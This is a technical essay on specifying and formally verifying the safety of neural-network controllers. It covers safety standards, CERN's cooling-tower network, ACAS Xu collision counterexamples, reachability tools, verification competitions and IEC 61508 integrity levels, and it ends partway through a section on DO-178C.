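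This works because the vessel's invariant set is already known. If the engineers had to find it first, the rewriting would be as hard as the original problem.

### Whether the standards prescribe this sequence

Fink and colleagues attribute the three-person workflow to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC 5469. Each of these documents supports part of it.

The first, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), comes closest. Its chapter on deriving safety requirements for AI includes a general workflow and a further stage for refining the requirements for machine learning. A worked example from BSI, the British standards body, refines the requirements and the definition of the input space iteratively, much as CERN's sequence does. However, the specification applies to road vehicles in series production.

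ISO/IEC 24029 deals with checking a network against a requirement. The draft of its second part, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), describes the classical approach in three steps: define a model of the system, define a requirement mathematically, and apply a formal method. Hazard analysis is not one of the steps, and the intended readers are AI engineers and quality engineers. The edition published in 2023 covers robustness properties, so a temperature limit on a closed loop is outside its main subject.

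The third document is a technical report that India has adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Its stated purpose is to make developers aware of risk factors, methods and constraints. It links hazard analysis to the distribution of the training data, but organises its three-stage principle around the realisation of an AI system.

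The division of labour among three professions therefore looks like CERN's synthesis of the documents, and a sensible one. The advice to use formal methods is older than any of those documents. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025) note in *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* that IEC 61508 and its process-industry counterpart, IEC 61511, recommend them. But Fink and colleagues report that IEC 61511 does not consider neural networks for safety functions, so a process plant has to take its procedure from another source.

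### CERN's cooling-tower network

CERN's most complete attempt to write and check such properties concerns the cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider. Hot water enters a tower from the top and air from below. The controller chooses between ventilation (fan on), showering (fan off) and bypass, and sets the fan speed. Its main objective is to keep the outgoing water within strict temperature limits while using as little energy as possible.

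Model predictive control can do this, but it needs more memory and computing power than a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged computer that runs most industrial plants, can easily provide. *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies a small network that imitates model predictive control. The network takes three temperatures as inputs and has four hidden layers of eight units. One part selects the mode and another computes the fan speed.

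The network is written as ordinary code for a Siemens PLC. CERN's tool PLCverif translates such code into a graph of program steps and passes it to a model checker, which searches for a violation. The team also tried nnenum, a specialised network verifier, and Z3, a general solver for logical and arithmetic constraints. The team limited each temperature to a plausible range in steps of 0.1 degrees, leaving 273,921 possible inputs, and checked six properties.

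| Property | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable modes | Does some input select each mode? | Yes, as intended |
| Reachable fan speeds | Does some input produce a speed in each of four ranges between 0 and 100%? | Yes, as intended |
| Fan-speed limits | Can the speed leave the range from 60 to 100% in ventilation mode? | Yes, which is a fault |
| Monotonicity | Can the network leave ventilation mode when all the temperatures rise? | Yes, contrary to expectation |
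| Overflow | Can a mode score that should be positive become negative through a numerical overflow? | No |
| Robustness | Can a slight change in the inputs change the mode? | Yes |

For the first two properties, the engineers wanted an input that selects a given mode. They asked the tool to prove that no such input exists, and it returned one as a counterexample. The overflow property is the only one in the table for which the tool had to rule out every input and succeeded.

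The robustness property could not hold together with the first property. A network that selects different modes for different temperatures must have borders between the modes, and a small input change that crosses a border changes the mode. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues treat the counterexamples to robustness as a map of these borders, which a control engineer can compare with what the controller should do.

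The team confirmed the fan-speed fault by entering the offending temperatures into Siemens's PLC simulator, which gave the same wrong output. Their published code shows how easily a requirement can change when it is written as code. Five of the six assertions begin with NOT, so that the tool looks for the forbidden case. The fan-speed assertion lacks the NOT, so read literally it requires every input to produce a forbidden speed in ventilation mode, and any input handled correctly refutes it. The same listing appears to number ventilation as mode 0 in one assertion and mode 2 in another. These may be printing errors, and the simulator check did not depend on them, but a process engineer who knew exactly how the fan should behave could easily miss them.

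The monotonicity assertion is narrower than the sentence it encodes. It compares one fixed set of temperatures with all hotter ones, whereas the sentence covers every starting point in ventilation mode.

The choice of tool also limited which properties the team could check. The specialised verifier took less than a second, but it accepted only one output and could not process the function that produces the mode scores. The team had to split the network in two, so it could not use this verifier to check the fan-speed limit, which depends on both outputs. PLCverif could express all six properties on the code itself, but it took 41 minutes to check the fan-speed limit and an average of 82 minutes for each mode. Testing all 273,921 input combinations took less than five minutes and covered every property, but a fourth input with 100 possible values would extend the test to eight hours.

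The six properties do not include the outgoing water temperature, the controller's main objective. Checking it would have required a model of the tower in the loop, and the team left closed-loop properties to future work. They based the six properties on what a sensible controller should do, not on a hazard. The fan-speed fault therefore shows that the network departs from its design, but not whether the water would ever become too warm. CERN had not deployed the network when Fink and Fernández Adiego described it.

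### The argument that refinement stops short of the network

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, an aerospace group, raised a more basic objection in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). It starts from how aircraft makers show that a system is safe. Engineers take a system requirement, such as a probability of catastrophic failure below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and refine it until every item, including every piece of software, has its own correct and complete specification. They then verify that each item does exactly what its specification requires.

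Clavière and colleagues argue that this breaks down for a network for two reasons. First, the expected behaviour of a network is usually given as a set of examples, which fixes the right answer only at isolated points. Second, even with a complete specification, training would not guarantee that the network met it, so verification could be impossible because the network is wrong.

The examples for the vessel might be a table that gives the correct command at each whole degree. A network could reproduce every row and still command full heating power at 59.5 °C, which would take the vessel to about 66.5 °C in one step.

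The Bureau of Indian Standards accepts much of the premise. It describes machine-learning functions as driven more by data than by specifications, and lists the lack of a prior specification among the problems of verification.

The first half of the argument is weaker for networks that imitate something that already exists. In their own test case, the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, the networks approximate lookup tables that engineers already had. The CERN network imitates an optimiser that can compute a command for any input. Both cases therefore have a reference, and the difficulty is that the network only approximates it. A controller that learned by trial and error from a reward has no such reference.

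One answer is that safety does not need a complete specification. Clavière and colleagues acknowledge research on partial specifications, which pair a condition on the input with a condition on the output. The vessel's condition κ(x) ≤ 29 − 1.1x is an example. It leaves nearly all of the network's behaviour unspecified but still rules out the hazard within the model. The claim that system requirements can't be refined to a network is therefore too strong in general. It holds for the network's full behaviour and, in practice, for safety requirements when nobody can find a suitable invariant set.

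Clavière and colleagues prefer a second answer, which is to state the requirement for the whole loop and give the network none of its own. They define a set E of states that could lead to a catastrophic failure. They then compute a set that is certain to contain every state the loop can reach up to a time τ, and check that it has no overlap with E:

R[0, τ] ∩ E = ∅.

In the aircraft example, E contains every position within 500 feet of the other aircraft, and τ is 20 seconds. In slides from November 2020, Clavière and colleagues report that the proof covered 90.3% of the starting situations and that the method identified the rest. This figure is a share of the possible starting positions and headings, some of which may occur far more often than others, so it is not the probability that the system is safe. The remaining situations are unproven but not necessarily unsafe. The requirement no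 longer includes the 10⁻⁹ per hour, just as the vessel's requirement no longer included the 10,000 years.

The third answer is to put requirements on the data. ISO's specification for road vehicles includes a safety analysis of datasets and the development of dataset requirements. Such requirements matter because, as the Bureau of Indian Standards warns, a model will be incorrect if its training data lacks important cases. For the vessel, engineers could require examples at every tenth of a degree from 50 to 60 °C, including examples with faulty readings. An assessor can check this requirement without analysing the network. But a network trained on a perfect dataset can still give a wrong command for an input between two examples, so data requirements reduce the risk without closing the gap that Clavière and colleagues describe.

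### Attempts at a common language

Several notations aim to make one of these hand-offs easier, and each covers a different part of the route.

**Signal temporal logic** suits control engineers, because its formulas refer to measured quantities and real time. For the vessel, one could write

G(x > 25 → F[0, 10](x < 20)),

which means that whenever the temperature exceeds 55 °C, it must fall below 50 °C within ten steps. The hand-written rule fails this requirement. From 58 °C with the worst disturbance, the vessel is still at 54.8 °C after ten steps, although it never crosses 60 °C. Deadlines like this are common in real plants, and a safe set alone doesn't express them. An optimiser can also use the logic's robustness number to search for the runs that come closest to failure. In its basic form it has no probabilities, and it treats a ruined batch and an explosion alike.

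FRET, a requirements tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, translates restricted English into temporal logic. An engineer writes a sentence such as "the vessel shall always satisfy temperature <= 60", and the tool generates the formula. The grammar has slots for when the requirement applies, what triggers it, which component is responsible, how soon it must respond and what must then be true. Filling them in raises questions that ordinary prose can hide, such as whether a condition counts only when it first becomes true or for as long as it stays true. Fink and colleagues cite FRET as a model for a toolset that safety and control engineers could use directly, and CERN has connected it to PLCverif. Such a tool might well have prevented the missing NOT, but it can't reveal that 60 °C is the wrong limit, and the basic sentence has no slot for the severity of the harm.

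**VNN-LIB** is a file format for static properties, and verification tools commonly support it. The user gives the permitted range of each input and a linear condition on the outputs that would count as a violation, and the tool searches for an input that produces one. The format does not represent time or the plant. The vessel's limit on the command depends on the temperature, but many tools expect separate conditions on inputs and outputs. To work around this, an engineer can add an output z = κ(x) + 1.1x to the network and ask whether z can exceed 29 for any temperature between 52.7 and 60 °C. The file then contains the number 29 but not its derivation, so if someone later finds that the plant's growth factor is 1.15, nothing in the file shows that the property is out of date.

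**Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA)**, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts at the other end. Many traditional methods look for components that break. In STPA, analysts draw the plant, its controllers and the people above them as a set of control loops, and ask how each command could lead to a hazard. A command may be missing when the plant needs it. It may be present when it causes harm, come at the wrong time, or last too long or too short. For the vessel, four unsafe control actions would be:

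- The controller does not cool at full power when the vessel is at 60 °C.
- It heats at more than 1.5 when the vessel is at 55 °C.
- It starts full cooling one step after the vessel has reached 60 °C.
- It stops cooling once the vessel has fallen from 60 to 58 °C, after which the worst disturbance takes it to 61.8 °C.

The first two have the form of a static property, with a condition on the input and a prohibited output. A safety engineer could therefore hand them to a formal methods expert almost unchanged, although the numbers have to come from the control engineer's model. The other two concern timing and need a temporal formula.

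Analysts then ask what could cause each unsafe action. The causes include much of what the formula left out, such as a thermometer that sticks at 30 °C or a growth factor that has drifted from 1.1. STPA is mainly qualitative, so it does not produce the figure of one run in 3,650, and it can't show whether a particular network would ever issue the unsafe command.

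## Verifying the network and verifying the loop

All three professions use the word verification for checking that a system meets its written requirements. A formal methods expert who has verified the vessel's network has proved that every input in some range produces an acceptable output. A control theorist who has verified the loop has proved that every trajectory from some set of starting temperatures stays below 60 °C. For a functional safety engineer, verification means checking at every stage of development, by review, analysis and test, that the result meets the requirements from the stage before, and keeping a record of how this was done.

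DO-178C, the aviation software standard that Clavière and colleagues discuss, works in this last way. Such a process can catch errors that a proof can't. A solver works only from the assertion it is given, so it could not have detected the missing NOT in CERN's fan-speed assertion, but a reviewer who compared the assertion with the requirement might have noticed it. However, even a complete set of signed reviews doesn't prove anything about the temperature.

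"Validation" also means different things in different fields. Safety engineers validate a finished system by checking that it does what its users need in its real setting. Machine learning researchers hold back part of their data as a validation set and use it to choose between versions of a network. Suppose an engineer trains twenty networks for the vessel and keeps the one with the lowest error on 1,000 held-back temperatures. A machine learning researcher could fairly call that network validated. A safety assessor would object that nobody has yet connected it to a vessel, and that its error on new temperatures will probably be higher because the engineer chose it for its low error on the held-back ones. Clavière and colleagues use the word in a third sense, with "validated simulation" meaning a numerical method that encloses the plant's true motion within guaranteed bounds.

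### Checking the network alone

Verification tools usually start by searching for an input that violates the property, because finding one is the quickest way to settle whether the property holds. The search often follows the gradient of the network's output towards the forbidden region. If it fails, the tool still has to prove that no such input exists.

One way to do that is bound propagation, in which the tool carries a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. Take the two-unit network that reproduces the hand-written rule:

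u = ReLU(4 − 0.6x) − ReLU(−4 − 0.6x) − 4.

Suppose the vessel is between 20 and 23 °C, so that x lies between −10 and −7. The first unit then outputs between 8.2 and 10, and the second between 0.2 and 2. Combining the extremes gives a command between 2.2 and 5.8. The command is actually 4 throughout, because the two units rise and fall together. The bounds are sound, meaning that the true value always lies inside them, but they are loose because the calculation treats the two units as if they could receive different temperatures.

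Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping each unit's output as a formula in x for as long as possible. Here the formulas give (4 − 0.6x) − (−4 − 0.6x) − 4, and the x terms cancel, leaving exactly 4.

The cancellation is exact only if no unit switches on or off within the range. Between 30 and 40 °C, the first unit's input z = 4 − 0.6x falls from 4 to −2, and its output bends at z = 0. The tool therefore encloses the output between two straight lines. The upper line is (2/3)(z + 2), and the lower can be any line αz with α between 0 and 1. At 35 °C the upper line gives 2 but the unit outputs 1, so the tool can prove only that the command is at most −2, although it is −3. In a deep network, each layer adds this kind of slack to the bounds from the previous layer.

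An exact alternative is to hand the whole problem to an optimiser. For the same unit, with output y, a mixed-integer program contains the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 4δ, y ≤ z + 2(1 − δ), with δ equal to 0 or 1.

The constraints force y = z if δ is 1 and y = 0 if δ is 0. The numbers 4 and 2 come from the bounds on z, which is why even tools that use optimisation run bound propagation first. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers express the same choice as a logical "or" between two linear cases. When an SMT solver finds that a combination of cases is impossible, it can record the reason and skip other combinations that would fail in the same way.

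Each ReLU unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units has about 10⁹⁰. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) credits Katz and colleagues with proving that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete when the conditions on its inputs and outputs are linear, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every instance. Many instances are much easier than the worst case because a narrow input range leaves most units fixed on or off.

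Branch and bound uses this. Suppose an engineer wants to show that an undisturbed vessel between 30 and 40 °C will be at most 38 °C one step later, which means 1.1x + u ≤ 8 for x from 0 to 10. Simple intervals give at most 11 for 1.1x and at most 0 for the command u, so the bound is 11, which is too loose to settle the claim. The tool then splits the range at x = 5. In the lower half the bound is 5.5. In the upper half u is at most −3, so the bound is 11 − 3 = 8, which completes the proof. If either half had remained undecided, the tool would have split it again.

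A tool can also split on a unit, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. This helps when there are too many inputs to halve one by one, as with an image of thousands of pixels. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and units on larger ReLU networks.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 current tools, most of which combine several of these methods. The winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds on a graphics processor, tunes slopes such as α to tighten them, and branches where they remain too loose. For smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programming. Another entrant, SuperSimple, deliberately omits branching. It searches for a counterexample, computes linear bounds, and stops if neither settles the question. α,β-CROWN solved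 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. SuperSimple solved 1,551, so nearly half of the instances could be solved without branching.

Rounding remains a weakness. Most of the algorithms reason about exact real numbers, but a computer rounds at every operation. The vessel's condition requires a command of −4 or lower at 60 °C, with no tolerance, so a rounding error of a millionth can turn a pass into a violation. In earlier competitions, one tool could therefore prove a property that another refuted, and the rules could count both answers as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn a proof only if it exactly violates the property when a fixed reference program runs the network.

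### A verified network that overheats the vessel

Suppose a tool proves that the vessel's network gives a command of −3.5 or lower whenever x is at least 28. This means that at 58 °C and above, the network cools at nearly 90% of full power or more. The safety property seems sensible and is easy to check.

Now let the network output exactly −3.5 in that range, and let the disturbance stay at +1. The loop becomes

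x(n+1) = 1.1x(n) − 3.5 + 1 = 1.1x(n) − 2.5.

At x = 25 the growth and the net cooling would balance. The vessel starts at 28, which is 3 degrees above that point, and the gap grows by a tenth at every step:

x(n) = 25 + 3·1.1ⁿ.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, °C | 58.0 | 58.3 | 58.6 | 59.0 | 59.4 | 59.8 | 60.3 |

The vessel passes 60 °C on the sixth step, even though the proof is correct and the network has the property at every step in the table.

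The property was the wrong one because satisfying it does not guarantee that the vessel stays below its limit. The condition that guarantees this, κ(x) ≤ 29 − 1.1x, requires a cooling command of only 1.8 at 58 °C but 4 at 60 °C. A constant 3.5 is more than enough up to about 59.5 °C and too little above that. The property also does not restrict the network below 58 °C. A network that heats at full power at 57.9 °C would satisfy it and reach 64.7 °C in one step, even without a disturbance.

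A network can also violate the property and still be safe. If an engineer changes the hand-written rule to cool at 3 between 58 and 59 °C, the new rule violates the −3.5 property. It still meets the condition everywhere, so the modelled vessel never exceeds 60 °C.

### Carrying a set around the loop

To verify the loop, a tool computes reachable sets. It starts with all the permitted initial states and bounds the commands the network can issue for them. Using the plant model, it then computes a set that contains every state the plant could reach one step later under any possible disturbance. It repeats the process from that new set. If none of the sets touches the forbidden region, the loop is safe for the steps computed. Most real plants move continuously, so the tool also has to bound the states between commands.

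The difficulty is that the slack in one round becomes part of the input to the next. If the vessel starts between 29 and 31 °C under the hand-written rule, the bound r on its true deviation from 30 °C changes by r → 0.5r + 1 each round and never exceeds 2. A tool that uses simple intervals calculates the two effects separately, so the plant can enlarge the deviation to 1.1r and the command can add another 0.6r. Its bound changes by r → 1.7r + 1 until the command reaches its limit of 4, and by r → 1.1r + 5 after that.

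| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bound on the deviation | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bound from simple intervals | 1.0 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 10.5 | 16.6 | 23.2 | 30.5 |

By the sixth step, the tool can't rule out 60 °C for a vessel that never actually gets above 32 °C, because the calculation has paired the hottest possible vessel with the command the network would give to the coldest.

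Dividing the starting range into smaller pieces hardly helps here. Even if the vessel starts at exactly 30 °C, the disturbance widens the set to one degree on either side after one step, and the same sequence follows one step later. The tool would have to split the set at every step, and the number of pieces would multiply.

Modern tools instead track how the command depends on the state. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, represents sets as polynomial zonotopes, which can describe curved shapes and preserve this dependence. Other tools use Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval that bounds the remaining error. For the vessel near its target, either representation would let the 1.1x and −0.6x terms partly cancel, giving the true bound.

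New slack still enters wherever a unit switches within the set, wherever the plant's equations are nonlinear, and whenever the tool simplifies a shape that has become too complicated to store. *ReachNN* (2019), for example, lists some outcomes as "Unknown" and gives the number of steps after which the computed sets begin to blow up. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) omits an earlier tool, Sherlock, from its accuracy comparison because Sherlock's results loosen so fast as the number of control steps increases.

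Most of these methods also cover only a fixed number of steps. A tool can sometimes extend the result to all time if one of the sets it computes lies inside an earlier one. This is easy for the vessel, because every state within 2 degrees of the target leads to another state within 2 degrees. But no algorithm can verify every loop for all time. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* cites the known result that questions about the unlimited repetition of piecewise-linear functions are undecidable in general, and a linear plant with a ReLU network is such a function. Fink and colleagues point to Lyapunov and barrier functions as an alternative that covers unlimited time, if they can be found.

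### ACAS Xu: ten properties and a collision

The best-known test of both kinds of verification is ACAS Xu, a system that directs an unmanned aircraft to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

Its designers computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in lookup tables. According to Clavière and colleagues, the tables take up more than 2 GB, too much for older avionics. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to approximate them, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine intervals of time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six layers of 50 units. It takes the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds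 as input and scores each advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

The networks need about 3 MB, which is plausible because 45 networks with some 13,000 parameters each, at four bytes per parameter, take up 2.3 MB. This is a saving of a factor of about 700 or a little more, which the literature often rounds up to 1,000.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties of these networks along with Reluplex, an SMT solver built to check them. One of the properties requires a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Ladner and colleagues report that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. In later work the same researchers checked four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. The set is still part of VNN-COMP, which now allows 116 seconds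 per instance.

Each of these properties concerns a single calculation by a single network. The property about an intruder ahead does not require the turn to be in a useful direction, the next second's advisory to continue that turn, or the aircraft to miss each other.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions. They assumed conditions that favored the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude.

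Bak and Tran's method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach a network, so a finite number of ordinary runs shows everything the networks can do, and there is no need to analyse their layers. They divided all the possible collisions into 1,267,200 pieces, one for each combination of 4 positions, 11 speeds for the system's own aircraft, 12 for the intruder, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for vertical movement. They worked backwards from each piece by computing which states could have led to it one second earlier, keeping those for which the networks would have given the necessary advisory, and repeating the step. If they reached a state in which the aircraft were still more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, they had found a complete path to a collision.

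They usually found one in less than a minute. When they replayed the encounters with the original networks, without the rounding, the aircraft still collided.

In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft, which begins to turn as soon as the intruder is in range but can't get clear in time. A longer range might prevent this. A second encounter is harder to excuse, because the system's own aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's line of flight when the advisory turns it back into the intruder's path. In a third, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to +180 degrees. The two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely root cause.

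They did prove that no collision is possible in their model for part of the range, when the system's own aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and applies to the version with rounding, not to the original networks. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, close the gap by 2,400 feet between checks. The collision zone is only 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it undetected. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time. The limitation does not affect their counterexamples, in which the aircraft are inside the zone at the moment of the check.

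Clavière and colleagues made the opposite trade-off in the partial proof described earlier. It covers every instant, but only when one aircraft flies at 700 feet per second and the other at 600, both at the same altitude, where 5 of the 45 networks are in use.

Bak and Tran also ran random encounters in batches of 1.5 million and found that collisions are rare. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch averaged 17 collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the vertical gap was closing, the average was 0.07 per batch, or one in 21 million. Most of the collisions at equal altitude occurred when the system's own aircraft was slow and the intruder was fast, with mean speeds of 133 and 998 feet per second. (One sentence in their paper reverses these speeds.) Across 150 million encounters at equal altitude, the system's own aircraft never collided while flying faster than 452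 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882.

These rates depend on sampling encounters evenly from the whole operating range, but encounters in real traffic are not spread evenly. A safety engineer would want to know how often real encounters resemble the bad ones, and whether the system prevents more collisions than it causes. Designers commonly judge collision avoidance by comparing the number of simulated collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran warn that a system can do well on that measure and still steer a particular aircraft into a collision it would otherwise have avoided. One such path makes the prototype unsafe under the strict definition of safety, whereas under the risk definition its safety depends on how often it causes and prevents collisions.

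Frequent retelling can obscure the limits of this finding. It applies to the published networks of an early prototype, and another set of weights could behave differently. It doesn't show whether any system in service has these faults. It also leaves open whether the compression caused the collisions, because Bak and Tran compared the networks with simulations of the same networks, not with the lookup tables, which might fail in some of the same encounters. The result does establish that a collision can occur without imperfect sensors, slow pilots or evasive intruders. A verifier could answer all 186 benchmark questions correctly without revealing any of these paths to collision.

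### Two competitions

Each task has an annual competition. VNN-COMP has tested verification tools on networks alone since 2020. ARCH-COMP, a set of friendly competitions for verifying physical systems under computer control, has had a category for neural-network control loops for eight editions. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the category's latest results.

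| | VNN-COMP 2026 | ARCH-COMP 2026, neural-network category |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the check | Usually one pass through a network | A network and a plant over time |
| Entrants | 13 tools from 11 teams | 4 tools |
| Problems | 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances | 12 benchmarks |
| Network size | About 100 to 138 million parameters | Up to about 68,000 parameters |
| Plant | Usually none | 2 to 12 state variables |
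| Time covered | Not applicable | 0.4 to 40 seconds |
| Ranking | By points | None |

The 68,000 parameters are those of a spacecraft-docking controller with two hidden layers of 256 units, the largest network whose layers Sasaki and colleagues describe. The largest network in VNN-COMP, an image classifier, has about 2,000 times as many. That contrast is weak evidence about controllers, which are often small. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each, and CERN's cooling-tower network is smaller. VNN-COMP includes the largest networks as challenges, so the tools may not be able to verify them.

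In the main track of VNN-COMP, α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University, including Bak, produced it in two months by having the AI system Claude write the code. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, but 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 from nnenum. They usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they discover a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. They therefore hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that an independent program can check. An assessor who has to rely on a verifier would want such a proof too.

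A few VNN-COMP benchmarks include part of the control loop by building a model of the plant into the network. One contains nine control tasks with two to six state variables each. The competition's new file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, also allows conditions that link inputs to outputs, such as the vessel's limit on the command. Engineers previously had to alter the network to express such conditions.

The ARCH-COMP results are more mixed. CORA attempted 23 instances, proved 14, found violations in 7 and left 2 undecided. The violations include five of the eight cases in VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises an aircraft to climb or descend. They also include a double pendulum whose controller is labelled "more robust".

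The proofs often cover a narrow range of starting conditions. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front starts at a speed between 32 and 32.2, and in another benchmark a small vehicle starts at between 1.5 and 1.51. To prove that a controller can balance a pole on a cart, the CORA team had to shrink the starting range to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, leaving less than 3% of the original volume. Closed-loop proofs for ACAS Xu had the same limitation before Bak and Tran, who addressed the full range of speeds.

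The difficulty of verification depends on more than the number of state variables. CORA proved the property for a quadrotor with 12 state variables in 33 seconds. The docking spacecraft has only four state variables and linear equations of motion, but CORA spent 95 seconds on it without reaching an answer. The simulated trajectories looked stable, but the computed set grew very large. The spacecraft benchmark has the largest network, a wide range of starting positions and 40 successive commands, all of which allow the over-approximation to grow more.

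How a network is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. In one benchmark, two controllers of identical size steer the same robot past the same obstacle. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to prove the safety of the controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but 2.3 seconds for the one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

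## What counts as failure and as evidence

A counterexample from a verifier proves that a controller can do something wrong. Functional safety engineers also ask how often it will happen and whether the cause is a worn-out part or a mistaken design, which IEC 61508 treats differently. The computer that runs a neural network can fail from either cause, but the learned function can fail only from a mistaken design.

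### Hazards and integrity levels

IEC 61508 divides the life of a safety system into 16 phases. In the first five, engineers define the equipment, analyse its hazards and decide which safety functions must reduce which risks. The next eight cover planning, building, installing and validating those functions, and the last three cover operation, modification and decommissioning.

The hazard analysis can be qualitative. One example method in the standard uses six classes of likelihood and four of consequence. Under this method, an event that happens between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years is unacceptable in any circumstances if it would kill several people. An equally likely event that would cause major injuries but no deaths is tolerable, provided that reducing the risk would cost more than the improvement is worth.

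Engineers then assign each safety function a safety integrity level, which sets a numerical target. The first scale below is for functions needed at most once a year, and the second is for those needed more often or continuously.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
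| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The vessel's independent trip fails, on average, once in every thousand demands. If the network triggers it at most once in ten years, the per-demand scale applies, and the trip is at the strict end of SIL 2. A policy that overheats the vessel in 1% of its daily runs would trigger the trip more than once a year, so the engineers would have to use the hourly scale.

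The network's own target, one failure in ten years, is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, just above the SIL 1 band. Engineers may not claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ for a control system that they have not developed to the standard, but this target doesn't require one, so the vessel's network can remain an ordinary controller. If an explosion were tolerable only once in 100,000 years and the trip stayed the same, the network could fail only once a century, which is inside the SIL 1 band. The engineers would then have to develop the network as a safety system or, much more easily, install a better trip.

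### Random and systematic failures

The numerical bands work well for hardware because engineers can measure the rates at which thermometers and valves wear out, and can reduce the risk of failure by duplicating parts. If two thermometers each fail one time in a thousand, independently, both fail at the same time one time in a million.

A systematic failure comes from a flaw in the design. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) gives the IEC's definition as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or something similar. A network that heats at full power at 59.5 °C will do so every time it receives that reading. A second copy will make the same mistake, so duplicating the network doesn't prevent the failure.

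Software does not wear out, so IEC 61508 prescribes how engineers should develop it instead of asking them to measure its failure rate. Each component receives a grade for the quality of its design process, and a safety function's safety integrity level (SIL) can't exceed that of its lowest-graded component. For example, a trip with SIL 3 hardware and SIL 1 software is rated SIL 1. The link between the prescribed techniques and the numerical bands rests on the standards committees' judgement, not on measurement.

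Part 3, which covers software, lists techniques in tables and grades them for each level. Three of the entries in the 2010 edition bear on learned controllers:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods for specifying software requirements | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Tests that cover every branch of the code | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
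| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

The last row covers only programs that detect and correct faults in the safety system, an idea that predates modern machine learning, not artificial intelligence in general. Developers may still use a technique marked "not recommended" if they justify it during safety planning and the assessor agrees. The row doesn't apply to the vessel's network, which is an ordinary controller outside the safety function.

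Ladkin sees a more serious obstacle in that the techniques in IEC 61508 depend on analysing the software's internal structure, which nobody can usefully do for a trained network. He notes that this objection does not apply to most older, symbolic AI, whose explicit rules suit standard methods. Statistical testing could in theory replace the missing analysis, but he calls its use for safety-related software controversial.

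### What code coverage measures

Aviation has its own software standard, DO-178C. Its first edition appeared in 1982, well before IEC 61508, although the National Academies list it among the standards that expand on IEC 61508. DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Like IEC 61508, it prescribes activities and sets no failure rate for software.

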